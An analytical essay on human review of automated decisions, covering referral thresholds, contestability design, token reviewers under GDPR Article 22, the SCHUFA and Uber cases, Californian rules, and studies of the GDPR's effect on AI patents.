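Suppose 250 of a lender's 1,000 daily applications fall below the 0.88 threshold, but its officers can review only 100. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) showed that the best policy is to add a "shadow price" for each reviewer's time and raise it until the workload fits the reviewer's capacity. If 100 applications fall below 0.77, the lender can lower the threshold to that level by treating each review as if it cost €130, which is the actual €20 plus a shadow price of €110. Officers then review the cases where they improve most on the model, which aren't always the ones where the model is least sure.

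The same mathematics implies that an organisation could comply with a rule that requires people to decide a fixed share of cases even if its reviewers contribute almost nothing. If the model is better at every kind of case, the least harmful way to fill the quota is to give people the cases where the model's advantage is smallest. Those could well be obvious approvals that anyone would get right.

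The calculation can also include waiting time. If each day's delay costs €5 and the queue is 20 days long, a referral costs another €100 and the threshold drops from 0.88 to 0.78. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) designed an algorithm that adjusts its threshold to the backlog in this way, for a language model that can pass questions to experts. On medical exam questions, accounting for the queue lowered avoidable costs only when the experts couldn't keep up.

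Their algorithm also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it can check an answer only if an expert reviews it. This is a version of the selective labels problem. After a few lucky results, a system could stop referring a type of case and so never get the reviews that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the algorithm use the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the results so far, so it refers more cases at the start. With 50,000 cases and a fixed threshold of 0.88, their formula implies about 250 reviews before the algorithm relies on the model at a confidence level where the model is right 97% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, just above the threshold, the algorithm needs about 6,600 reviews.

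They assume that experts are always right and that a review reveals the correct answer, which is more realistic for benefit claims than for loans.

Reviewers also get tired. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. They built a referral system that tracks how many cases a person has already handled. In one simulation, the person's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% as they warm up, then falls towards 70% as they tire. With the lender's figures, the referral threshold would rise from 0.88 to 0.98 and then fall to 0.68. The system beat methods that assume constant accuracy on several image-recognition tasks, but the researchers simulated the people and their fatigue.

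Flexible thresholds may lower costs, but they treat similar applicants differently. An application with a confidence of 0.80 would get a review when reviewers are free but not when they are busy, and the applicant would never know. A right to review on request limits this rationing. The lender can make applicants wait, within any deadline the law sets, but it can't deny them a review because the queue is long.

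Another way to choose cases for review is to look for unusual decisions. In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus (2020) proposed training a model to predict how a court's judges would decide a case, then reviewing the decisions that differ most from the prediction. The prediction is roughly an estimate of how many judges would have disagreed. They prefer this to filing fees, which disadvantage poorer people and are rarely high enough to screen out weak appeals. A lender could use the same method to find refused applications that most of its loan officers would have approved, but it would miss mistakes that most of the officers share.

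### Contestability by design

Referral rules do not settle what happens after someone objects to a decision. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), the legal scholar Marco Almada proposed "contestability by design" in response to two problems with the right to human intervention in data protection law. It was unclear which decisions the right covered, and people might lack the information to use it or face a reviewer with their own biases. Almada's proposal treats the ability to contest a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life, starting before anyone writes code.

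According to Almada, users and third parties must at a minimum be able to get a person to intervene effectively in a decision. People can also contest a system before it decides anything, by challenging how a model represents them or the choice of data. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, describes this as participatory design and notes that it has a practical appeal, since reviewing every complaint by hand may be far too much work.

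*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea and others from the research literature into a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features are safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls for correcting or overriding a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The practices include checking quality before and after launch and involving affected people in design. One suggested safeguard is a second automated system, run by somebody else, that checks each decision. When the two systems disagree, a person reviews the case. The second system would also create a record of decisions that outsiders could examine.

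For the woman whose file contained a stranger's missed payment, such a system might work as follows. When the lender refuses her, the software saves her file as it stood that day, the source of each entry, the version of the model, her score of 570 and the cut-off of 600. She disputes the missed payment through an online form and attaches a bank statement. An officer compares the two, deletes the entry and runs the same version of the model again, which gives 625. The officer can approve the loan without the developers' permission. The officer then records that the file had combined two people's records, and the software reports this to the team responsible for matching names to files.

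The saved version matters because the lender may have since replaced its model. If the officer ran the corrected file through a newer model and got 590, nobody could tell whether the first refusal had been a mistake. Many developers would keep such records anyway, because they need them to find faults. The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, and Colorado's draft rules would require organisations to record what the reviewer did and why. A form for new evidence and an officer with power to change the result are less useful for ordinary debugging, so a lender is more likely to add them because of the law.

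Australian administrative law offers a cheaper option. Lyons and colleagues note that good practice there is to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond before it becomes final. A lender could similarly show the woman the missed payment and give her a week to dispute it. The model would then score a correct file the first time, and no officer would have to reverse the decision. This would delay decisions for everyone who gets a warning, including people with nothing to correct.

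Lyons and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of review that need different software. In a merits review, the reviewer reconsiders the facts and can make a new decision. In a judicial review, a court checks only whether the process was lawful and may send the case back. Colorado's example of the rejected store card, where the reviewer just confirms that the system worked as intended, is closer to judicial review. A log of the score and threshold is enough for that kind of check, but a merits review needs the underlying evidence and a way to add more.

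Some recent work argues that developers have concentrated too much on explanations. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. People who seek recourse accept that the decision was right and want to know what they can do to get a different one, such as pay off a credit card, while people who contest a decision believe it was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability more narrowly than Alfrink and colleagues do, as giving people information they can use to demand that an organisation revoke a decision. The information must be compelling evidence by the standards of the setting, not just a hint that something may have gone wrong. By that standard, telling the woman that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan helps her seek recourse but doesn't help her contest the refusal.

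*Beyond Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that even a good explanation achieves little unless people also have access to evidence, somewhere to take a complaint, clear standards for judging it and an effective remedy. This means much of a developer's work lies outside the model. For example, a lender could build every screen in the framework and still fail its applicants by understaffing the appeals desk.

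It is unclear how well these designs work in practice. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues point out in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024) that researchers have tested little of this design knowledge with the people who would have to apply it.

### What overseers and applicants want

A small German study shows how easily the people who oversee a system can misunderstand their job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people, all of whom had graded university work in computer science or psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

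Most of the graders began by regrading every answer and comparing their results with the AI's. They soon found this frustrating and impossible in the time available. After discussing it, they preferred to concentrate on a subset, such as answers given no points or full points, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. They wanted the software to show how confident the AI was, sort the answers by that confidence and make their own role clear.

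When the groups then sketched their ideal screens, two of them left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it would tempt people to go back to grading everything. This design suits Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't require a person to examine every case. It would be a poor design under a rule that requires meaningful human involvement in each decision, because an organisation using it would have no evidence that anyone had looked at a particular case.

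Participants also disliked taking points away. One felt responsible for leaving students worse off than if nobody had checked. Another had a better experience looking for students the AI had wrongly failed. Reviewers who feel this way may be more willing to correct wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, although a study of 12 people can't establish that. The workshops also ended with paper sketches, so it's unknown whether the designs would help people catch more errors.

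The researchers drew on earlier work that lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions", meaning the motivation to do the job properly. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) also uses the phrase "fitting intentions", and calls for a clear interface and operators with the right expertise. So while law influences how systems are designed, research on effective oversight has also shaped the advice that regulators give.

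People affected by decisions want somewhat different things than overseers do. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Their ability to contest a decision depended on other people, such as front-line officials and third parties who could help them. An online form that only the applicant can use, with nobody to respond in person, would therefore exclude some people with good cases. A poster by Alfrink, also called *Contestable AI by Design*, addresses this by giving third parties their own way to examine a system and request intervention on behalf of individuals or groups.

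Yurrita Semperena also ran an online experiment about loans, based on the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR. Participants thought the process was fairer when it included explanations and a way to appeal, but there was no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. A later study found that human involvement did improve perceptions of fairness, and that it mattered who the decision-makers were. People might therefore value a reviewer more if they learn from the refusal letter what the reviewer knows and can change. These studies measured how fair a process seemed, which doesn't show whether its decisions were right.

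### Public administration in Finland and Germany

Unlike most of the rules discussed so far, Finland's limit the developer's choice of technology. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed public authorities to decide cases automatically only by following processing rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the law. Authorities therefore can't leave the decision to a model that learns its rules from past cases.

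The act also limits which cases an authority may automate. If part of a case calls for individual judgement, an official has to assess that part first. Suppose a student grant depends on age, enrolment, income and progress. Software can check the first three and count credits. If a student says illness explains the missing credits, an official has to consider whether it does, and the software can then complete the calculation. When an automated decision goes against a person, that person must be able to ask the authority for a free review, and the authority may not automate the answer.

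Finland's act clearly limits how automated systems can be designed, but the evidence that it changed what authorities built is weaker. The tax authority was already making automated decisions when the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that they lacked a proper legal basis. The act gave rule-based automation that basis. Nobody can observe how many authorities would have chosen a learned model without the act.

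Rule-based systems are easier to review, because an official can trace a wrong result to the rule that produced it. They aren't necessarily more accurate, since some of the false fraud findings in Michigan came from a simple fixed rule that averaged pay. The Finnish requirement that rules follow from the law should exclude some mistakes of that kind, but only if somebody notices them.

German tax law instead comes close to writing a referral rule into statute. Since 2017, the Fiscal Code has let tax offices issue assessments entirely by software when an official has no reason to look at the return. Risk management software selects the returns that need a closer look, and under the code this selection should take administrative economy into account, much as c does in the formula.

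But under the code, cost can't be the only basis for the choice. Officials must examine the cases that the software flags, and they must be able to pick out others themselves. The software must also select enough returns at random for a full check, and the tax authorities must regularly review whether it works properly. The random checks matter most for accuracy because they show officials the errors in returns that the software classified as safe, including errors in the taxpayer's favour, which appeals would almost never reveal. These requirements don't prevent the authorities from using a model learned from data to select the returns.

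Under the code, an official also has reason to handle a case if the taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated field of the tax return. The field lets people present new evidence before the decision, including circumstances that the software's developers didn't foresee. A similar field would have been easy to add to an online loan application, where the woman could have explained that she shares her name with someone who misses payments.

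The German system is harder to challenge in one respect, because taxpayers generally can't find out why the risk software did or didn't select their return. They can object to the assessment itself, but the code forbids publishing details of the software if this could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax, since people who knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

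## Do organisations redesign their systems or add a token reviewer?

The Finnish and German laws regulate the software itself. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when no person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so an organisation can try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer without changing the software.

### What a token reviewer costs

If the lender in the earlier examples pays its officers €40 an hour, a €20 review takes half an hour. At that rate, a clerk who spends 15 seconds on each of the 100,000 decisions and always clicks "confirm" would cost about €17,000 a year, compared with €2 million for proper review of every decision and about €62,000, including fixed costs, for review on request.

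The clerk slightly delays each decision without improving its accuracy. If regulators count the clerk as human involvement, refused applicants are also worse off than if the decision had been openly automated, because they lose the right to have a person review it. The woman whose file contains a stranger's missed payment would still be refused, but without the appeal that could have corrected the error, and the developers would never hear about the fault.

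According to *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on Californian employment law, the researcher Ben Wagner named the use of token reviewers "quasi-automation" in 2019. The problem already existed under the 1995 predecessor of the GDPR's Article 22, which Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) describe in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* as rarely enforced and easily circumvented. They also point out that when a reviewer's involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22, the people affected have no right to learn about that reviewer. An applicant who receives a refusal letter signed by an officer, for example, can't tell whether the officer read her file.

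An organisation can also employ a careful reviewer at a stage where the review has little effect. Suppose software ranks 1,000 job applications and a recruiter reads the top 100. The recruiter makes a real decision about each of those 100 people, but nobody has looked at the other 900. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, criticise the assumption that only the last decision in such a process counts. They would read "decision" to include a ranking or recommendation that leads to a particular result. As they acknowledge, this reading gives the word "solely" in Article 22 little effect, and courts normally assume that legislators meant every word.

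### Guidance, SCHUFA and the recruitment inquiry

The Article 29 Working Party's guidance against token review addresses the clerk who confirms every automated decision, but it covers less fully a reviewer who has full authority, receives a score from another company and nearly always follows it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party and brings together the national data protection authorities, endorsed the guidance in 2018, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

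In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, applicants could have been unable to hold either company responsible, since the bureau hadn't refused anyone and the lender couldn't explain how the bureau had calculated the score.

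According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), the ruling also settled the dispute over Article 22's first paragraph in favour of the Working Party's reading that the paragraph is a prohibition in principle, not a right that people have to invoke.

Having a loan officer review the score no longer protects the bureau if the officer nearly always follows it. This puts part of the duty on the company that built the model and can fix it. But the court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. If officers refuse 98% of applicants below the cut-off and 10% of those above it, the score plainly decides most cases. If they refuse 70% and 40%, it looks more like one factor among several. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one lender and not at another, and the bureau may not know how each lender uses it.

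Mike would go further and count several small automated steps together if their combined effect is serious. For example, a delivery rider loses little by missing one order, but loses income if the software moves them down the queue for every order. Under this reading, a company couldn't avoid the article by splitting a decision into steps too minor to count on their own.

The EDPB has chosen recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in the same year. They could ask employers how many applicants the software rejects before a recruiter opens the file, and how often recruiters depart from its ranking. But recruitment raises many other data protection questions, such as how long employers keep applications, so token review may be a small part of the inquiry.

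The European Commission takes a similar position in its draft guidelines on the AI Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under these guidelines, adding a person who can't overturn a system's output doesn't stop the system from being high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, under an amendment in force since July 2026.

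### Uber

Dutch courts and the Dutch data protection authority have examined how Uber removes drivers from its platform. The courts dealt with drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious behaviour, and two members of its risk team then had to agree before a driver lost their account.

In March 2021 an Amsterdam court held that Uber's decisions about four drivers were not automated, because the involvement of two employees was enough. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that Uber still had to show two of the drivers the data behind its decision, because it hadn't told them what they had supposedly done.

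Two years later, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the risk team had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court found no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation, so Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, reports that the court found the decision was solely automated. In October 2023, Uber had still not complied with the judgment, and a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

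The regulator's case began separately, with a complaint from 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took the complaint to the French data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The Dutch authority handled the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. It had already fined Uber €10 million and €290 million over other parts of the same complaint.

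This time the authority found that, between 2018 and 2022, software had temporarily blocked drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare. It had also blocked accounts, temporarily or permanently, because of low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The authority also found that the company had told them too little about the automation.

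The Dutch regulator's €825 million fine against Uber is the second-largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion fine. It is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the maximum (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The regulator hasn't published the number of drivers affected.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports the company's main arguments: fraud suspensions were usually brief, it never automated permanent deactivations, and only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. It is unclear how firmly Uber denies the finding on permanent removals, because *Dutch privacy watchdog fines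 Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company as saying that it "no longer" makes them through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

The violations have stopped, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber refers to "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). If so, the 2026 fine can't have caused the change, though the complaint, the investigation or the lawsuits may have.

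Uber's published policies show roughly what replaced the old system. In *Understanding why drivers can lose access to their accounts*, its page for Italy, Uber promises that "there will always be a manual human review". Except in the most serious cases, drivers can request a review of any decision that removes them for more than seven days. They can also send further information, including audio or video where the law permits.

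On the equivalent page for Ghana, *Understanding why drivers and couriers can lose access to their accounts*, Uber promises human review only "where possible". Article 22 may have made Uber promise more in Europe, but the Ghanaian text may just be older, and Uber also uses "always" in its policy for Colorado, where the GDPR doesn't apply. The in-app Review Center, where drivers contest a removal, isn't limited to Europe either, since Uber has described expanding it in the United States.

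According to the Ghanaian page, Uber also averages a driver's last 500 ratings, excludes those from overly negative or biased riders, and warns drivers whose average is approaching the minimum. These measures can prevent a mistaken removal before any reviewer sees the case, but Uber doesn't say when or why it introduced them. Uber has committed itself to human review and built a channel for appeals, but it is not known whether its fraud software has become more accurate, or how many of the software's flags the reviewers reject.

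An appeals channel may also exist but not work. In April 2026 Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in San Francisco. The group alleges that Uber ignored Proposition 22, a Californian law that requires it to offer an appeal to drivers it removes (Anne Wallace, *USA*, 2026).

None of the penalties in the Dutch cases was for token review itself. The regulator fined Uber for decisions made without human involvement, and the €584,000 was for disobeying a court. A company considering adding a reviewer who only confirms the system's decisions can't tell from these cases how large its fine might be.

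### Two Californian rules

Under California's privacy rules on automated decisions, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. Offering appeals can be much cheaper. At the costs in the lender's example, if 5% of 100,000 people opted out, deciding those 5,000 cases by hand would cost the business €100,000 a year, while reviewing 600 appeals would cost €12,000.

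The exception therefore encourages developers to build the kind of appeals channel that contestability by design calls for. It also keeps everyone in the automated process, so the model still receives data on people who would otherwise have opted out. But the business doesn't have to change the model itself. A clerk who confirms decisions without ever looking at the files wouldn't help the business avoid the rules, because that doesn't count as human involvement under them.

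California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, requires human review before an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker based primarily on an automated system's output. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, examples of the person's work or interviews with witnesses. An employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading, and may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. After the decision, the worker receives a notice and can ask for a description of the data. This account is based on SmarterArticles' summary of law firms' analyses.

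This rule may affect what the software stores. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes. If the system keeps only a weekly productivity score, her supervisor has nothing to check. If it records when the scanner was idle, the supervisor can compare those times with the first-aid log and find that she was being treated for a cut. Developers who want to sell to Californian employers therefore have a reason to keep records of the underlying events and make them easy to find.

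An employer could try to avoid SB 947 by arguing that it relied mainly on a manager's evaluation and not on the software. If the manager based the evaluation on the software's dashboard, it will agree with the software but add no independent evidence. SmarterArticles raises this concern about people who check a system using its own numbers, and cites Amazon as an example. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon said supervisors could override it. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency in roughly a year, but SmarterArticles does not report how often supervisors intervened.

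The penalties are also low, at up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the Act. If corroborating a dismissal takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, an employer saves money by skipping it unless the chance of a $500 penalty is above one in five.

Together, the two Californian rules may give workers a better check before dismissal but less opportunity to object afterwards. A reviewer who has properly corroborated a dismissal, understands the software's output and has authority to stop the dismissal would probably count as human involvement under the privacy rules. The employer would then owe the worker neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

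### How often is review nominal?

The share of human reviewers who merely confirm the machine's output is unknown. It can't be estimated from court cases, because only disputed decisions reach court. Mike's survey of European cases does show that human review fails the legal test if the reviewer lacks either criteria for interpreting the output or the authority to depart from it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that laws exempting systems with some human involvement encourage organisations to advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. They propose observing reviewers at work and surveying them about how often they override the machine, but give no figures on overrides.

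The American bail judges described earlier overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so their involvement was not nominal, although it usually made decisions worse. TransUnion's workers, who had about 32 seconds for each disputed item, were much closer to token reviewers.

An auditor could start by checking how often reviewers agree with the model and how long they spend on each case. In the earlier Colorado example, a model and a reviewer who were each right 95% of the time disagreed in almost one case in ten. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each of 10,000 cases and disagrees with the model in ten of them is very unlikely to be examining the files.

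But a regulator shouldn't turn the override rate into a target. Suppose the lender's model gets 10% of its 100,000 decisions wrong, and the lender tells its clerk to reverse 5% of decisions at random so that its review looks independent. The clerk would correct about 500 errors and create about 4,500, raising the total from 10,000 to about 14,000. Planting cases with known errors in the reviewers' queue would be a better test, much as in the *EduPanel* experiment with experts. An auditor would need to plant correct decisions too, or reviewers could pass by rejecting everything.

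### Penalties and proof

Whether a fine deters token review depends on what genuine review would cost. Suppose a lender with a turnover of €50 million uses the clerk for six years, about the time between the French drivers' complaint and the August fine. If it were then fined 1.85% of turnover, as Uber was, it would pay €925,000.

A review duty is much easier to enforce when complying with it costs little. Using the clerk instead of proper review on request saves the lender about €45,000 a year, or €272,000 over the six years, and the fine outweighs this saving if the chance of getting caught is above 29%. If the lender had no exception and had to review every decision, using the clerk would save it €11.9 million, and it would come out ahead even if the regulator were certain to catch it. With the maximum fine for a company of this size, €20 million, the chance of getting caught would have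 to be above about 60% to outweigh that saving.

Bauer's model concerns penalties that companies promise each other in contracts, not regulators' fines. The starting point is that a customer can't tell from an AI system's output whether the provider has people who could catch and reverse a mistake. The provider can make its claim credible by promising to pay if the work fails. Let v be the value of the work, L the promised payment and θ the probability that the customer can prove a failure. To compensate the customer fully on average, the payment must satisfy

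L ≥ v / θ.

For work worth €10,000, if customers can prove half of all failures, the provider must promise €20,000. It also needs enough money or insurance to pay, and courts have to enforce the promise. If courts enforce at most m times the value of the work, the promise can succeed only when

m ≥ 1 / θ.

If a court limits payment to the customer's actual loss, m is 1, and the promise works only if customers can prove every failure. Failures are harder to prove when the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it use the same underlying model and share its mistakes. If this lowers θ from 0.8 to 0.6, the necessary m rises from 1.25 to about 1.67.

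Bauer then makes m depend on the market. English courts can enforce a payment larger than the actual loss if the payment protects a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that courts would recognise an interest in keeping capable human reviewers only if promises of this kind already distinguish the providers that have such reviewers. But the promises can do that only if courts enforce them.

Expectations can therefore settle at either of two levels. With Bauer's figures for England, the multiple rises towards a high, stable level if companies expect courts to enforce more than about 1.77 times the loss, and falls back to 1 if they expect less. A long enough withdrawal of insurance can also push the market to the lower level, where it stays after the insurance returns.

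A computer has checked the core of the proof, so the doubts concern the assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest on which the argument depends. Bauer also runs a firm that sells compliance advice. The threshold of 1.77 is only an illustration, because Bauer chose the values to fit legal sources and earlier work and did not estimate them from data on contracts. The condition m ≥ 1/θ is more useful. It shows why a bigger penalty can be a poor substitute for better proof, since someone has to be able to show that the review failed.

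### Records and a responsible person

Even a weak duty to involve a person can help to produce evidence that human review is more than a token step. Lazcoz and de Hert accept that Article 22 of the GDPR has given individuals little, but argue that human intervention also serves to make organisations answerable for their systems. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so one that relies on a reviewer to stay outside Article 22 needs evidence that the reviewer plays a real part in the decisions.

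In the Uber appeal, for example, the court expected Uber to show that the two employees in its risk team had really reviewed the drivers' files, and Uber couldn't. The drivers didn't have to prove that the employees had ignored the files. Similarly, if the lender kept a log of the confirming clerk's decisions, 100,000 approvals at 15-second intervals would be strong evidence that the reviews weren't real.

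Lazcoz and de Hert want organisations to use data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data, to plan this evidence. The lender's assessment could say who reviews decisions, how much time they have, what information they see beyond the score and how often they change the outcome. The lender would update it while the system was running. Lazcoz and de Hert don't think human intervention is enough without such governance, but the lender would still largely be assessing itself.

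Records also help only if somebody obtains them. In the Uber case, the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, and a human rights organisation brought their complaint. An individual who is refused a loan would rarely have that support.

Naming a responsible person risks creating a "moral crumple zone". According to SmarterArticles, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in 2019 for a human who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails. A loan officer with 15 seconds per file could lose their job over a wrongful refusal, even though a vendor built the model and a manager set the workload. The lender could assign responsibility more fairly by also recording who approved the model, chose the cut-off of 600 and set each officer's daily number of files.

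## Have these rules reduced AI innovation and adoption?

A lender that finds such record-keeping too much trouble can drop its model or never commission one. Wallace and Castro predicted this kind of response before the GDPR applied. Researchers have since counted patents, product sales and software releases to see whether it happened. Some found that the GDPR reduced AI innovation and others found no effect, but none separately measured the effect of human review or the right to contest.

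### Comparing growth with and without a law

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much innovation changed where the GDPR applied, then subtract the change over the same years where it didn't. The subtraction is needed because AI patents were rising almost everywhere, so counting European AI patents before and after the GDPR wouldn't show what the law did.

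Suppose inventors in country A file 100 AI patents a year before a new privacy law and 130 a year after it. In country B, which has no such law, the number rises from 200 to 300. The estimated effect of the law is

(130 / 100) / (300 / 200) − 1 = −13%.

If patent filings had grown as fast in country A as in country B, country A's inventors would have filed 150 patents. The law may therefore have reduced filings by 20 a year, even though they still rose.

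This method works only if A would have grown as fast as B without the law. Researchers can check whether the two grew at the same rate before the law, but not whether they would have continued to. If B gained a large new AI company in the year the law passed, researchers using this method would mistake the resulting gap for an effect of the law. They would also overstate the worldwide loss if the law made inventors move from A to B, since each patent that moved would lower A's count and raise B's.

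### AI patents

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, estimated one of the larger losses. They used 559,962 AI patents from the US patent office, covering 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. They compared EU members with countries that had weaker privacy laws, and left out Japan, Israel and four others whose laws were about as strict as the GDPR. EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than the comparison predicted. (The model uses logarithms, and its coefficient of −0.108 converts to a fall of 10.2%.)

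Yoon and colleagues measure the effect from 2011, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, revived the reform of the EU's privacy rules. The Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and it applied from 2018, but they argue that inventors react to a coming law long before it applies. The two groups of countries had followed similar paths from 2003 to 2010 and diverged afterwards, which supports the comparison.

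But a lot else happened in Europe after 2011, including the euro debt crisis. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, also took off soon afterwards, and it may have favoured countries with large technology companies whatever their privacy laws. Yoon and colleagues adjusted for economic growth, research spending and the size of high-tech industry, and got consistent results when they left out the countries with the most patents. They also report an effect when they use 2016 or 2018 as the start date, but this doesn't rule out other causes, because a gap that opened in 2012 for some other reason would still make the years after 2018 look worse than the years before.

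Countries also differed widely from the average. Yoon and colleagues estimated that the loss was smaller in more individualistic countries and larger where people were more averse to uncertainty. For countries with the lowest scores on "indulgence", a measure of how freely people pursue enjoyment, they report 103% fewer patents, but a fall of more than 100% is impossible. The coefficient behind that figure converts to a fall of 64%, and it describes a country with a score of zero, so it is best read as a sign that the effect varied.

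*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024), a study from Oxford, found a much smaller loss and a change in the kind of AI that companies patented. It used patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. It compared applicants by how much they depended on EU markets, so an American company that sells mostly in Europe counts as more exposed than one that sells only at home. The study divided AI methods into data-intensive ones, mainly deep learning, and data-saving ones, such as hand-written rules, synthetic data and transfer learning (adapting a model trained for another task).

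Frey and colleagues found that after the GDPR, patent applicants more exposed to the law filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones, with EU-based companies driving most of the change. In a later review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein report that data-saving patents rose by 1.6%, data-intensive patents fell by 1.5%, and EU companies' AI patents fell by 1.1% overall. Frey and colleagues also found that the law strengthened the position of established companies.

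Wallace and Castro predicted that companies would use less data and simpler models, and the change was in that direction but small. It is also unclear how much simpler the models became, because the data-saving systems include both hand-written rules, which are easy to explain to a refused applicant, and neural networks trained on synthetic data, which are as hard to explain as any other neural network.

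In a narrower comparison, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors (2025), found no statistically significant change in the number of AI patents or in the share that used data-saving methods. It compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel from 2011 to 2021. A study of only five countries could easily miss a 1% change. Yoon and colleagues also left out Israel, among other countries, because its privacy law is so strict, and comparing one strict country with another tends to hide the effect of strictness.

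### The case that regulation did no harm

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in the July London School of Economics paper *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, rejected the idea that it does. They found no absolute decline in applications to the European Patent Office after the GDPR, the EU's climate programme or the AI Act. But country A's patents didn't decline either. A law can reduce innovation while total patent applications keep rising, so the comparison with other countries matters more than the absolute trend.

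For the GDPR, the result of that comparison depends on which patents are counted. Between 2015–2017 and 2019–2022, patents in computer security and cryptography grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević then kept only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which they treat as a sign of quality. These patents grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States.

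The reversal depends on the filter, which appears to count a joint filing by a French company and a German one as international, but not a joint filing by companies from California and Texas. The faster European growth could therefore reflect more cooperation between neighbouring countries as well as better inventions.

Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted average of the United States (70%) and Japan (30%) chosen to match the EU's record before the GDPR. After 2018, the share of patents in privacy technology was 4.6 percentage points lower in the real EU than in the synthetic one. To see whether that was unusual, they repeated the analysis for 11 other countries, treating each as if it had adopted the law. The EU's result ranked third of the 12, so a gap like this could easily arise by chance.

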